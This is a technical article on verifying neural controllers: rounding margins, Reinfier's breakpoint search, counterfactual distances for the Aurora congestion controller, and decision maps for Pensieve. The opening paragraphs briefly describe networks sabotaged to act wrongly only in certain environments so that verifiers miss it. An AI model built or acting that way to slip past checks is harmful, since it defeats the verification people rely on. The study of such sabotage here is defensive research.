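One study tested ten verifier set-ups on networks built to behave normally in some environments and wrongly in others. With the same weights, a digit classifier could be right on 98% of test images in one environment and on almost none in another. Each set-up missed the bad behaviour in at least two of the networks. Proving the result in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about a different computation from the one that runs.

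These networks were sabotaged. In an ordinary controller, rounding errors are usually tiny and unlikely to invalidate a proof that the output stays below −0.1. But even tiny errors matter when searching for the nearest counterfactual, because it lies right where the verification result changes.

### Running the deployed network and adding a margin

The engineer should run the deployed network on the counterfactual, with the same precision, software, hardware and batch size as in use. If the order of additions can change from run to run, one successful run is not enough, and the engineer should also require the output to pass the boundary by a margin δ larger than the rounding error.

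The lower end needs a margin too, because nobody can run the network on every input within l. The verifier should prove that the output is at most −δ, rather than just negative.

For the small controller with δ = 0.001, the nearest input with an output of at least 0.001 is 0.3337 away. The output is at most −0.001 for every input within a distance of 0.3330. The engineer can report that the radius lies between 0.3330 and 0.3337 if the deployed network's rounding error stays below 0.001.

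Choosing δ is harder. It can be estimated by comparing the deployed network's outputs with high-precision ones on many inputs, but this can miss the worst case. A mathematical bound on the rounding error covers every input but may be much larger than the errors that actually occur. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, combines both kinds of limit. Measured errors don't protect against a network from an untrusted source, because its maker may have arranged for the error to appear only in certain environments.

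Szász and colleagues describe one situation in which a practically sound verifier would be feasible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed network always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules, the verifier's bounds also cover the deployed output. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to limit. A small controller that runs on a single processor could plausibly meet either condition.

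The margin adds little to the gap between l and u where the output is steep. Under L∞, within one linear region, a margin of δ adds 2δ divided by the sum of the absolute slopes. For the small controller this sum is 3, so a margin of 0.001 adds less than 0.001. If the sum were 0.03, the same margin would add about 0.07.

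## Searching over the property's parameters

Bisection on the radius changes only one number in a property. An engineer may also want to know how far the other numbers, such as the ends of each measurement's range or the limit on the output, can move before the verdict changes. Reinfier, a tool by Yang and colleagues, searches for breakpoints, the parameter values at which the verdict switches between "proven" and "falsified".

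### Properties with free parameters

The engineer writes the property as a template, with letters in place of some numbers. For the small controller, a template might be "for every x1 and x2 between 0 and s, the output is negative". Reinfier substitutes a value for s, passes the resulting property to an existing verifier such as Marabou, and uses the verdict to choose the next value. For any positive s, the output on this square is largest at the corner (s, s), where it is 3s − 4, so the breakpoint is s = 4/3.

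The free parameter can also be a limit on the output, as in "for every x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, the output is below c". The largest output over these inputs is −1, at (1, 1). The property therefore holds exactly when c is above −1, so the breakpoint is c = −1. For the aircraft network's score, the breakpoint would be the true maximum, which cannot be determined from a proof that the score stays below 1,500.

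Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already run both kinds of search on Aurora, using whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL. One search keeps the input ranges fixed and bisects a limit on the output. The other fixes the upper end of the range of send ratios and raises the lower end until the controller always cuts its rate. Each search took a few seconds but had only one free parameter, whereas Reinfier allows several.

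### How the search works

The engineer puts the parameters in order and gives each one a range and a precision. In the revised paper that Yang and colleagues posted in February 2025, the search then runs as follows:

1. For every parameter except the last, step through the range from its lower end, in steps equal to the precision.
2. For each combination of these values, verify the property at both ends of the last parameter's range.
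3. If the two verdicts differ, verify the property at the midpoint, and move whichever end has the same verdict as the midpoint.
4. After a "falsified" verdict, move that end to the parameter's value in the violating input instead of to the midpoint.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the ends are closer together than the precision, then record a breakpoint.

Testing both ends first improves on whiRL 2.0. As printed, its search over send ratios assumes that the property holds at the upper end, and returns that end even if every query fails.

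Step 4 needs some interpretation because the search has to derive a value of s or c from a violating input, which consists of measurements. According to *Reinfier*, the tool's page in the Python package index, a query returns this input along with a verdict and the number of time steps it covered. For the square, the natural choice is the smallest s whose square contains the input, so (1.4, 1.3) gives s = 1.4. For the output limit, the natural choice is the output at that input. At (0.9, 0.8) the output is −1.4, so the property fails for every c up to −1.4, and the search can raise the lower end of its range to that value.

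Suppose Reinfier searches for s between 0 and 2 with a precision of 0.02. The property holds at 0 and fails at 2. It holds at the midpoint, 1, and fails at the next midpoint, 1.5. If the verifier returns the violating input (1.4, 1.3), the upper end drops to 1.4. The property then holds at 1.2 and 1.3 but fails at 1.35, where the violating input might be (1.34, 1.33), which lowers the upper end to 1.34. The property also holds at 1.32 and 1.33, which leaves the interval from 1.33 to 1.34. The search takes nine verifier calls, as many as plain bisection would, so the jumps in step 4 saved no calls, though they narrowed the final interval a little.

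The paper's algorithm has two problems that an implementation should fix. First, it records the last midpoint it tested, which can be far from the breakpoint after a jump. For example, if the ends are 1.33 and 1.9, the midpoint is 1.615. A violating input at (1.334, 1.334) brings the ends within 0.004 of each other and stops the search, but the recorded value is still 1.615. Recording both ends is safer. Second, an "unknown" verdict at a midpoint moves neither end, so the loop repeats the same query forever.

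The running time depends mainly on the parameters that the search steps through. Suppose there are three parameters, each between 0 and 1, with a precision of 0.1. The first two take ten values each (the search never tries the upper end, 1), which makes 100 combinations. For each combination, the search checks both ends of the third parameter and up to four midpoints, so it makes at most 600 calls. With a precision of 0.01, there are 10,000 combinations and up to nine calls for each, or at most 90,000 calls. At one second per call, that takes up to 25 hours. Stepping through the third parameter as well would take a million calls.

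### When bisection is valid

Bisection finds the breakpoint reliably only if the verdict changes once. Yang and colleagues prove that if a property holds, it still holds with a smaller region of inputs or a wider range of allowed outputs.

If raising a parameter only relaxes the property, a property that holds at one value also holds at every larger value. Each square from 0 to s contains all the smaller ones, so lowering s relaxes the property. An output below c is also below any larger threshold, so raising c relaxes the property. In both cases, the verdict can change at most once as the parameter increases, for any network.

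A search over single inputs has no such guarantee. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base*, part of a library that generates counterfactuals, recommends binary search over a feature only if the predicted outcome changes monotonically with it. The output of the one-input network from the earlier examples, 0.5 x − 1 + 3 ReLU(−x − 0.5), is negative between x = −1 and x = 2 and positive outside that range, so a search over single values from −2 to 3 finds the same decision at both ends. For the nested intervals from −r to r, however, the verdict on "the output is negative" changes only at r = 1.

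Regions that slide instead of growing can also cause trouble. Suppose the small controller must make a clear decision, with an output of at most −0.1 or at least 0.1. Fix x2 at 1 and let x1 range over a window from w to w + 0.5. The output is then 2 x1 − 3, and the verdict depends on w:

| w | Outputs in the window | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to −2 | proven |
| 1 | −1 to 0 | falsified |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | proven |

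The breakpoints are w = 0.95 and w = 1.55, but a search from 0 to 2 gets "proven" at both ends, so it never starts bisecting and finds neither. An engineer could then conclude that the property holds for every window in between. This matters in practice because some of Yang and colleagues' own robustness properties for Aurora hold only in a central zone and fail on both sides of it. The printed algorithm adds a property to its list of breakpoints even when both ends are proven, which must be a mistake, because it has tested nothing between them.

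Their appendix gives a more general version that can also step through the last parameter and record every change of verdict. In steps of 0.1, it would find one change between 0.9 and 1 and another between 1.5 and 1.6. In steps of 0.9, it would test 0, 0.9 and 1.8, get "proven" each time and miss both changes. If the question allows it, it is better to fix one end of the window and move the other. The ranges from 0 to t are nested, so bisection finds their only breakpoint, t = 1.45.

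Yang and colleagues also count breakpoints to test whether a controller behaves intuitively. For example, worse packet loss should make a controller more likely to cut its rate, so the verdict should not switch back and forth as the loss in the property rises. A controller passes if linear stepping finds at most one breakpoint. However, every controller passes, even a badly trained one, if the regions are nested or the output conditions are ordered. All four properties they test on Aurora are of this kind, so Aurora would pass however it behaved. With a sliding window, a controller could fail.

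### From breakpoints to the nearest counterfactual

To find the nearest counterfactual with breakpoints, Yang and colleagues put a box around the original input x0. Each feature has its own half-width, the distance the box extends on either side of x0, and these half-widths are the free parameters. Among the boxes that contain an input with the target output, the search looks for the one with the shortest vector of half-widths.

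Their formula for this search, equation 13, needs the correction described earlier. The verifier must try to prove that no input in the box has the target output, so "falsified" means that the box contains a counterfactual. Their results table supports this reading for the two questions that cover only one network call. The postconditions of those questions begin with "Exist", which can only refer to some input in the box. In the other two, a safety question and a liveness question, "Forall" and "Exist" refer to the steps of a run. Increasing any half-width enlarges the box, so bisection on the last half-width is valid.

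If every input has its own half-width, the shortest vector is exactly as long as the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The proof has two parts:

- Let x* be the nearest counterfactual, and set each half-width to the size of the change in that input between x0 and x*. The box then contains x*, and the vector of half-widths is as long as the distance from x0 to x*. So the shortest vector is no longer than the nearest distance.
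- Now take any box that contains a counterfactual x. In each input, x differs from x0 by at most the half-width, so the distance from x0 to x is at most the length of the vector. So the shortest vector is no shorter than the nearest distance.

This works for L1, L2 and L∞, with or without weights, because these distances depend only on the sizes of the changes and never decrease when a change gets larger. It does not work for the Mahalanobis distance, which also depends on whether two measurements move in the same direction. It also fails if several inputs share a half-width, as Aurora's ten time steps seem to, because the search then minimises a different distance.

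In the small controller example, the box around (1, 1) has half-widths a and b. The output is largest at the corner (1 + a, 1 + b), where it reaches zero when 2a + b = 1. The shortest vector (a, b) that satisfies this equation under L2 is (0.4, 0.2), with length 0.447, which gives the same nearest counterfactual as before, (1.4, 1.2). Searching over the half-widths can therefore find L2 distances with a verifier that accepts only a range for each input.

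In practice, the search steps through every half-width but the last, and the best vector may lie between two steps. With steps of 0.25 for a, the results are:

| a | Smallest b that gives a counterfactual | Length of (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The shortest vector in the table is (0.5, 0), which is 12% longer than the vector to the nearest counterfactual. It also suggests that only x1 has to change, while the nearest counterfactual changes both measurements. Reinfier's algorithm could miss (0.5, 0) because, at a = 0.5, the box already contains a counterfactual when b is 0. Both ends of the range for b then give "falsified", and the search finds no breakpoint. The shortest vector it finds would then have length 0.56. The engineer can avoid this by accepting b = 0 as an answer when the property is falsified there.

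Any box that contains a counterfactual gives a correct upper bound on the distance, and the violating input itself may give a tighter one. With that correction, the grid's error is also bounded. If we round the nearest counterfactual's changes up to the next step in the dimensions searched on the grid, the resulting box still contains it. With three half-widths, the first two searched in steps of h, the best L2 length is therefore too large by at most √2 h plus the bisection's precision, provided that the ranges are wide enough and every query finishes. For h = 0.1, the grid adds at most about 0.14. The half-widths published for Aurora probably have an error of this kind, since the first two are always multiples of 0.1.

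The search could also skip much of the grid. As a rises, the smallest b that gives a counterfactual never increases, so the value found for one a can be the upper end of the search for the next. Once a alone exceeds the best length so far, larger values of a cannot improve on that length. In the table, this rules out a = 0.75 without any calls. The printed algorithm uses neither shortcut, but users could add both without weakening the result.

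With only one half-width allowed to vary at a time, the same search measures how important each feature is. Starting from (1, 1), x1 alone must change by 0.5 to reverse the small controller's decision, and x2 alone must change by 1. Yang and colleagues use the reciprocal of this distance as the importance, so x1 is twice as important as x2. (Their formula for this search has the same mistake as equation 13.)

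### The gap in training

Reintrainer, the companion training method, uses breakpoints to set the penalty when a network violates a property. After a few rounds of training, it verifies the required properties. If one fails, it relaxes a single parameter and measures the gap between the required value and the nearest breakpoint. For example, if the small controller had to keep its output below −2 on the unit square, the gap would be 1. In the next rounds, each violation reduces the network's reward. The penalty grows with the distance from the violating state to the edge of the property's region, and Reintrainer multiplies it by a factor that grows with the gap. In a test on balancing a pendulum, this factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which rises from 0.5 at a gap of zero towards 1. Over 20 training runs for each method, adding the factor improved the average reward from −151.9 to −144.8. Ordinary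 training without penalties averaged −146.5, which is too close to −144.8 to show a difference because results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. The factor also makes every penalty smaller, by up to half. Yang and colleagues did not test a constant factor of similar size, so the improvement may come from the smaller penalties rather than from using the gap.

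## Results on a learned congestion controller

Yang and colleagues tried Reinfier's counterfactual search on Aurora, the small congestion controller that Eliyahu and colleagues had already verified with whiRL. They report four results, each with a distance. How useful these distances are to an engineer depends on what Aurora's inputs mean and which values they can take.

### What Aurora measures

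When several senders share an Internet link, each must decide how fast to send. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue, which raises latency (delay). Once the queue is full, the link drops any more that arrive. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) used trial and error in a simulator to train a controller called Aurora to choose the sending rate, rewarding throughput and penalizing latency and loss. Researchers still build on Aurora. For example, *Fair-Aurora* (2026) compares ways to make several such controllers share a link fairly.

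Aurora divides time into short intervals and keeps its rate fixed within each one. From the receiver's acknowledgements, it computes three statistics per interval:

- Latency inflation, which Jay and colleagues call the latency gradient, is how fast the latency is changing. A value of 0.01 means that it grows by 10 milliseconds every second. The value is negative when latency falls, but on a link that delivers packets in order it cannot go below −1, because a later packet would then overtake an earlier one.
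- The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval so far. It is therefore at least 1.
- The send ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 if every packet arrives, 2 if half are lost and 10 if 90% are lost. It has no upper limit.

(The paper defines the statistics but gives no numerical ranges. These limits follow from the definitions.)

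The network takes the last ten values of each statistic and outputs one number, a. If a is positive, Aurora multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a, and if a is negative, it divides its rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of 7.275 raises the rate by 18%, and an output of −1.119 lowers it by 2.7%.

The original network uses tanh, a smooth activation function that many verifiers don't support. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Yang and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they compare their verdicts with whiRL's, which makes sense only for the ReLU version. The results below therefore probably apply to the retrained ReLU network rather than the original controller.

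### The four searches

| Search | What it looks for | Change in latency inflation, latency ratio and send ratio | Published distance | Recomputed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-to-raise | A positive output, starting from −1.119 | 2.20, 1.20, 0.16 | 2.511 | 2.511 |
| Raise-to-cut | A negative output, starting from 7.275 | 0.40, 0.90, 0.92 | 1.348 | 1.348 |
| Liveness | A larger region in which the rate can stay unchanged | 0.00, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
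| Safety | A smaller region in which the rate always falls | 0.60, 0.40, 0.87 | 1.130 | 1.130 |

Each distance is the square root of the sum of the three squared changes. The small discrepancy in the liveness search probably comes from rounding, since a change of 0.172 in the send ratio would appear as 0.17 but give a distance of 0.199.

The cut-to-raise and raise-to-cut searches each start from one input and look for the nearest counterfactual. Yang and colleagues give only three numbers for the starting input, so the same three presumably apply to each of the ten intervals.

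Reinfier proved that Aurora does not get stuck at its current rate when network conditions are excellent, meaning a latency inflation between −0.01 and 0.01, a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, and a send ratio of exactly 1. The liveness search looks for a smallest enlargement of these ranges that breaks this property. According to the result, the output can be about zero once the range of latency ratios extends 0.10 further on each side and the range of send ratios 0.17 further.

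The safety search looks for a smallest shrinkage. It starts from the claim that Aurora always cuts its rate when latency inflation is at least 0, the latency ratio at least 1 and the send ratio at least 2, with an upper limit of 100 on each. That claim is false, so the search raises the three lower limits until it holds, which happens at 0.60 for latency inflation, 1.40 for the latency ratio and 2.87 for the send ratio. At a send ratio of 2.87, about 65% of packets are lost.

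The condition printed for the liveness search is weaker than it should be. Aurora breaks the original property only if it keeps its rate unchanged at every step of a repeating run, but the printed condition requires an output of about zero only at some step. A run in which Aurora holds its rate once and then changes it would meet that condition without breaking the property. The difference disappears if network conditions stay constant, because Aurora then receives the same input and gives the same output at every step. The paper doesn't state how many steps the search covered.

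### Where the searches start

For the cut-to-raise search, Yang and colleagues list the original input as (2, 2, 10), in the order latency inflation, latency ratio, send ratio. But they print a box centred on (0, 1, 1). With the published half-widths, that box covers send ratios from 0.84 to 1.16, so it doesn't contain the original input.

The cut-to-raise search was probably centred on (2, 2, 10), and the printed box is probably a mistake, because the liveness search gives a result that doesn't fit a centre of (0, 1, 1). The liveness search starts from a tiny region around (0, 1, 1), and the output reaches about zero within a distance of 0.2. If the output at (0, 1, 1) were −1.119, a slightly larger change should normally make it positive, so the cut-to-raise search should have ended near 0.2 rather than at 2.511. If the output there were already positive, the cut-to-raise distance would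 be zero.

Around (2, 2, 10), a distance of 2.511 suggests that Aurora may raise its rate while losing about 90% of its packets, as long as latency looks good enough, since the send ratio hardly has to change. Around (0, 1, 1), the same distance would instead suggest that Aurora's decision is very stable in a quiet network. The reading around (2, 2, 10) would fit whiRL's finding that Aurora does not always cut its rate under heavy loss when latency is steady. Such heavy loss was probably rare in training, where Jay and colleagues used random loss rates of up to 5% and starting rates of up to 150% of the link's capacity.

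The raise-to-cut search has a worse problem, because its starting point, (−0.70, 0.50, 1.00), cannot occur. A latency ratio of 0.50 means the current latency is half the lowest latency so far. Even if the lowest value excluded the current interval, ten such ratios in a row would require latency to fall about a thousandfold. The distance of 1.348 therefore doesn't measure how close any real connection is to a rate cut.

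The safety search starts from a possible region that differs from the one in whiRL's safety property. That property covers links with short queues, where heavy loss occurs although latency stays steady and close to its minimum. It limits latency inflation to between −0.01 and 0.01 and the latency ratio to between 1.00 and 1.01. The region found by the safety search begins at a latency inflation of 0.60 and a latency ratio of 1.40, so it excludes every state the original property covers.

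Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report one way to repair the original property. If the two latency ranges stay as they are, the lower limit on the send ratio has to rise by 48.11, from 2 to 50.11, before Aurora always cuts its rate. At that point, 98% of packets are being lost. An engineer who took 1.130 as the size of the original property's failure would badly underestimate it.

### Impossible states inside the boxes

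A box that extends equally far in both directions can easily include values that the measurement cannot take. Latency and send ratios cannot be below 1, but the raise-to-cut box includes latency ratios from −0.40 to 1.40 and send ratios from 0.08 to 1.92. The liveness box includes latency ratios from 0.90 to 1.11 and send ratios from 0.83 to 1.17.

Yang and colleagues publish the size of each box but not the input that reverses the result, so readers can't tell whether that input is possible. In the liveness search, it might have a send ratio of 1.17, which is possible and means a loss of about 15%, or a send ratio of 0.83, which is impossible. Setting the lower limits of both ratios to 1 would remove this doubt, and the true nearest distance could only stay the same or grow.

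Some histories are impossible even though each value in them is possible. One example is (2, 2, 10) repeated ten times. If latency inflation is 2 in every interval, latency keeps growing, so the latency ratio cannot stay at 2. An exact constraint linking the two measurements would need the length of each interval and the lowest latency in seconds, which the network doesn't receive. Jay and colleagues left out absolute latencies on purpose, so that the controller would work on links with very different delays. An engineer could still add a rough constraint, for instance that the latency ratio may not fall while latency inflation is clearly positive.

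### How far the distances can be trusted

Yang and colleagues add up the three changes without rescaling them. A change of 0.1 in latency inflation is ten times the limit that whiRL's properties set for a steady network. The effect of a 0.1 change in the send ratio depends on the starting value. Going from 1 to 1.1 raises packet loss from zero to 9%, while going from 10 to 10.1 raises it only from 90% to 90.1%. So although 2.511 is more than twelve times 0.199, one result is not necessarily twelve times as robust as the other.

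The distances also measure only the three half-widths. If all ten intervals change by the full amount, the full Euclidean distance is about 0.62 for the liveness search and 7.9 for the cut-to-raise search.

The search may also have missed the shortest change. Reinfier probably searched in steps of 0.1, which can add about 0.14 to the distance, as explained earlier. That is only 6% of a distance of 2.511 but more than 70% of a distance of 0.197.

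The liveness result may be wrong for a second reason. In a separate analysis of four inputs, including (0, 1, 1), Yang and colleagues found that altering the output took a much smaller change in latency inflation than in the other two features. It is odd, then, that the nearest change in the liveness search doesn't involve latency inflation.

The printed algorithm could explain this, because it can miss a box that already contains a counterfactual when the last half-width is zero. If widening latency inflation by one step of 0.1 lets the output reach zero, the search finds no breakpoint there. The true nearest change would then be at most 0.1, about half the published distance. A single query that widens only latency inflation, by 0.1, would settle the question.

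The paper gives no running times for these searches beyond saying that finding breakpoints can be slow and that, once they are known, the answers take seconds. To reach 2.20 and 1.20 in steps of 0.1, the cut-to-raise search has to go through at least 23 × 13 = 299 pairs of values, with at least two verifier calls for each. Eliyahu and colleagues report that whiRL needed seconds for its easier properties of Aurora. If each call took five seconds, about 600 calls would take roughly 50 minutes.

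A mixed-integer program would probably work better for the two searches that start from a single input. The ReLU version of Aurora has 48 hidden units, so the program needs at most 48 yes-or-no variables. It could minimise the distance over all thirty inputs at once, with the correct limits on each, and it would return the counterfactual input itself.

### Agreement with an earlier tool

Yang and colleagues compare their results with those of UINT, a 2023 tool from Huang and colleagues. They say UINT turns questions about a network into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. UINT handles robustness questions but not safety or liveness questions, so they could use it only for the cut-to-raise and raise-to-cut questions.

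On the cut-to-raise question, the three reported numbers are the same for both tools. On the raise-to-cut question, the changes in latency inflation and the latency ratio also match, but the change in the send ratio is 0.92 for Reinfier and 0.9 for UINT. If 0.9 is rounded, the answers may be identical. If it is exact, UINT found a smaller box, with a distance of 1.334, and Reinfier's 1.348 is not the minimum.

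The agreement between the two tools is some evidence that the underlying verifier calls were correct. It is weaker evidence that the distances are the shortest possible, because both tools probably tried the same grid of values. A search over all real numbers would be unlikely to end on multiples of 0.1 for latency inflation and the latency ratio in both questions. The agreement is also no evidence that the starting points are sensible, since both tools answered the same questions.

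### A verdict on the wrong property

Before searching for counterfactuals, Yang and colleagues used Reinfier to check the four properties of Aurora that whiRL had tested. The two tools gave the same results for three. Both showed that under excellent conditions Aurora does not get stuck at one rate but can fail to raise its rate, and that under heavy loss it does not always cut its rate.

whiRL and Reinfier gave different verdicts on whether Aurora eventually cuts its rate if heavy loss continues while latency stays steady and close to its minimum. Reinfier's verdict was "falsified". Using whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues had found no counterexample in runs of up to eight steps, but the tool timed out after 24 hours on runs of nine and ten. Yang and colleagues list whiRL's verdict as "proven", which overstates what that search shows. They also cite whiRL 2.0, which Amir and colleagues can use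 to prove some properties for runs of any length.

Yang and colleagues blame an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL but don't say what was wrong with it. They say they contacted Eliyahu and colleagues, who confirmed the mistake.

The simplest possible counterexample would need only one input. If the loss and latency stay constant, all ten entries in the history are the same and the next input is identical to the current one. If Aurora's output for such an input is zero or more, it will hold or raise its rate forever. If Aurora has a counterexample of this kind, whiRL should have found it within seconds on the shortest runs. Instead, whiRL spent hours on runs of seven and eight steps, which fits the explanation that it was checking the wrong formula.

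An error like this would also spoil any counterfactual explanation of the verdict. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the small controller from the earlier examples slows down whenever both measurements are between 0 and 1.5. This is false, because the output at (1.5, 1.5) is 0.5. But if the engineer mistypes the upper limit for x2 as 0.5, the largest output is −0.5 and the verifier returns "proven". A search for the smallest enlargement then finds that every side can move outwards by almost 1/6 before the property fails. That calculation is correct for the mistyped limits, but it leads the engineer to conclude wrongly that the controller has a safety margin.

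A "proven" verdict comes without an input, but the search at least gives the engineer a point to inspect. The enlargement ends at (5/3, 2/3), where the output reaches zero. The engineer may notice that the query treats x2 = 2/3 as outside the region and so find the typing error. A similar check for Aurora would test whether each box contains the original input and whether the network's output at that input matches the published one. The first test is enough to expose the mismatch in the cut-to-raise search.

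Even a correct encoding contains choices that affect the distance to failure. Eliyahu and colleagues call their limits for good latency "fairly ad hoc". If they had allowed latency ratios up to 1.05 instead of 1.01, the liveness search would have started from a larger region and the distance could have been shorter, even though Aurora would have behaved the same. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) instead compares related runs of the same controller. Such comparisons can show, for example, whether the output always moves in the expected direction when a measurement rises. They need no fixed threshold for heavy loss, but they still need a range of states to cover.

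## What nearest counterfactuals show about a controller's decision boundary

If a network's output is continuous, its decision boundary passes through a nearest counterfactual input and comes no closer to the starting state than that input. For the small controller at (1, 1), under L∞, the boundary touches the square where both inputs range from 2/3 to 4/3 only at the corner (4/3, 4/3). The direction of the change from the starting state to the counterfactual can also show how strongly each measurement affects the decision.

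### Reading the direction of the change

Under L2, the shortest path to a straight piece of the decision boundary inside one linear region is perpendicular to that piece. Otherwise, part of the change would run along the boundary, and removing that part would give a shorter path that still reaches the boundary.

The direction perpendicular to the line 2 x1 + x2 = 4 is (2, 1), and these two numbers are also the slopes in the controller's formula. The nearest counterfactual under L2 changes the measurements by 0.4 and 0.2, which is the same 2 to 1 ratio, so the change shows the relative weights of the two measurements.

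The output at the starting state then gives the slopes themselves. If the output is g short of zero and the measurements change by d1 and d2, the slopes are

g d1 / (d1² + d2²) and g d2 / (d1² + d2²).

Here g is 1 and the sum of squares is 0.2, so the slopes are 0.4/0.2 = 2 and 0.2/0.2 = 1. One counterfactual is enough to recover the controller's formula around (1, 1). The other measures reveal less:

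| Measure | Change from (1, 1) | What it shows about the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5, 0 | The larger slope is 2 and belongs to x1 |
| L2 | 0.4, 0.2 | The slopes are 2 and 1 |
| L∞ | 0.33, 0.33 | Both slopes are positive and they add up to 3 |

Under L1, the nearest counterfactual would be the same whether the slope of x2 was 1.9 or zero. Under L∞, both measurements change by the same amount, regardless of how much each affects the output. If one had no effect, a solver could return any value for it within that distance of its original value, so even the sign of its change would be uninformative.

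Input limits can also make the L2 reading misleading. When x1 cannot exceed 1.3, the nearest counterfactual is (1.3, 1.4), as explained earlier. The changes of 0.3 and 0.4 make x2 look more important, but x2 changes more only because x1 has reached its limit.

### Where the boundary bends

The small controller's boundary has a corner at (2, 0), where the vertical part meets the sloping part. Suppose the controller is speeding up at (3, 0.25), and the engineer looks for the nearest input with an output of zero or less. The formula for the sloping part gives (2.1, −0.2), but x2 is negative there, so its unit is off and the output is still 0.2. The nearest input is the corner itself. Reaching it changes x1 by −1 and x2 by −0.25, a ratio of four to one. But the ratio of the slopes is two to one where x2 is positive, and x2 has no effect where it is negative.

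A nearest counterfactual can also be misleading near a bend in the boundary, even when it is not on the bend itself. From (1, −0.3), the nearest counterfactual is (2, −0.3), which changes only x1. From (1, −0.2), it is (1.88, 0.24), which changes x1 by 0.88 and x2 by 0.44. The distances are nearly the same (1 and 0.98), but the first counterfactual makes x2 look irrelevant, while the second makes it look half as important as x1.

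In the second case, the ratio is right for the boundary at (1.88, 0.24), but the formula gives slopes of 1.82 and 0.91 instead of 2 and 1 because it assumes a single linear region, and the path from (1, −0.2) crosses into another.

An engineer with access to the network's hidden units can check for this. If the same units are on at the state and at its counterfactual, and no unit's input is exactly zero at the counterfactual, the whole path lies in one linear region and the reading is safe. Repeating the search from a few neighbouring states is a rougher check, but it doesn't require access to the units.

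### Maps of Aurora and Pensieve

An engineer can draw the boundary from many points. Yang and colleagues step through two parameters of a property, collect the breakpoints, and fit a boundary to them. They drew four of these boundaries for Aurora, one for a safety property, one for a liveness property and two for robustness properties.

In the safety map, each point (a, b) represents the region of all states with latency inflation of at least a, a latency ratio of at least b and a send ratio of at least 2. The property holds at that point if Aurora cuts its rate in all of those states. In the liveness map, each point fixes all three statistics, so the property holds exactly where Aurora's output is positive. Only the liveness map therefore shows a slice of the decision boundary. The line in the safety map shows where the worst state in the region crosses that boundary.

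Yang and colleagues found that both lines were straight within the ranges they searched. A single linear formula would produce straight lines, so Aurora probably has few bends there. But the liveness map covers latency inflation only from −0.70 to −0.50, so it gives little information about the rest of the input space.

In the robustness maps, by contrast, the property holds in a central band and fails on both sides. Yang and colleagues call this boundary "coarse", but a linear controller would also produce a band, because the property requires the output to stay within 0.5 of its original value and so fails where the output is too low or too high. For the small controller, the band around (1, 1) is where 2 x1 + x2 lies between 2.5 and 3.5.

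The edges of the band are not decision boundaries either. One of the two maps starts from an output of −1.119, so its band runs from about −1.619 to −0.619, and Aurora cuts its rate at both edges. The other starts from 7.275, and Aurora raises its rate throughout that band.

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska use a method that doesn't depend on a grid. They apply it to Pensieve, a controller that picks one of six bit rates for the next piece of a streamed video. Pensieve has 25 inputs and about 110,000 trainable parameters. They fix 23 inputs and vary the other two, here the recent throughput and the amount of video in the buffer. A mixed-integer solver then lists every combination of on and off units for which a chosen bit rate has the highest score. Each combination gives one polygon on a map of the two varied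 inputs, and together the polygons show exactly where that bit rate scores highest.

Dethise and colleagues drew one map for a previous bit rate of 300 kilobits per second and another for 750. Pensieve keeps whichever of the two it used last in a zone between the areas where it picks 300 and 750, which avoids constant switching. With only six seconds of video in the buffer and throughput below 1,250 kilobits per second, it picks 300 in both maps. These results are exact, but only for the two slices. The maps also differ in their fixed inputs, because each map uses averages from the data for its own bit rate, so the previous bit rate may not account for the whole difference.

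They also measured how far Pensieve's inputs must change to alter its decision. The distance is L∞, with each change divided by the range of that input. Because L∞ reveals little about individual features, they repeated the search with only some of the inputs free to change:

| Inputs free to change | Steady artificial case | Real case with a close decision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.081 | 0.042 |
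| All throughput and latency readings | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| All throughput readings | 0.288 | 0.085 |
| Buffer level | 0.335 | 0.140 |

In the steady case, no error below about 8% of each input's range can change the decision. In both cases, the sizes of the upcoming video pieces don't affect Pensieve's decision, which would stay the same even if the 750-kilobit version were as large as the 4,300-kilobit one. Changing only these sizes therefore can't produce a counterfactual.

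A controller may have an option that never scores highest in the range of inputs checked. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues proved that this option never has the highest score when the last four throughput readings are all 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. In their introduction they claim this for every possible input, which is more than the detailed result supports. Pensieve still picks 1,200 occasionally because it chooses at random, weighted by its scores.

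### Verdicts that should change only once

Yang and colleagues' test of intuitive behaviour allows the verdict to change at most once as network conditions worsen. Aurora was bound to pass, as explained earlier, so the useful result is where the verdict changes.

One test searches for the largest output when at least half of the packets are being lost and latency is steady and near its minimum. The claim "the output is below c" becomes true at c = 86. If the search moved in steps of 1, as seems likely, some state in that region has an output of 85 or more. In that state, Aurora's update rule would more than triple the sending rate in one step, unless other software caps the increase. This is far more alarming than the "falsified" verdict on the original safety property, since an output of 0.01 would have been enough to falsify it. However, the state may be impossible, because the verifier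 can assign ten unrelated send ratios to the ten intervals.

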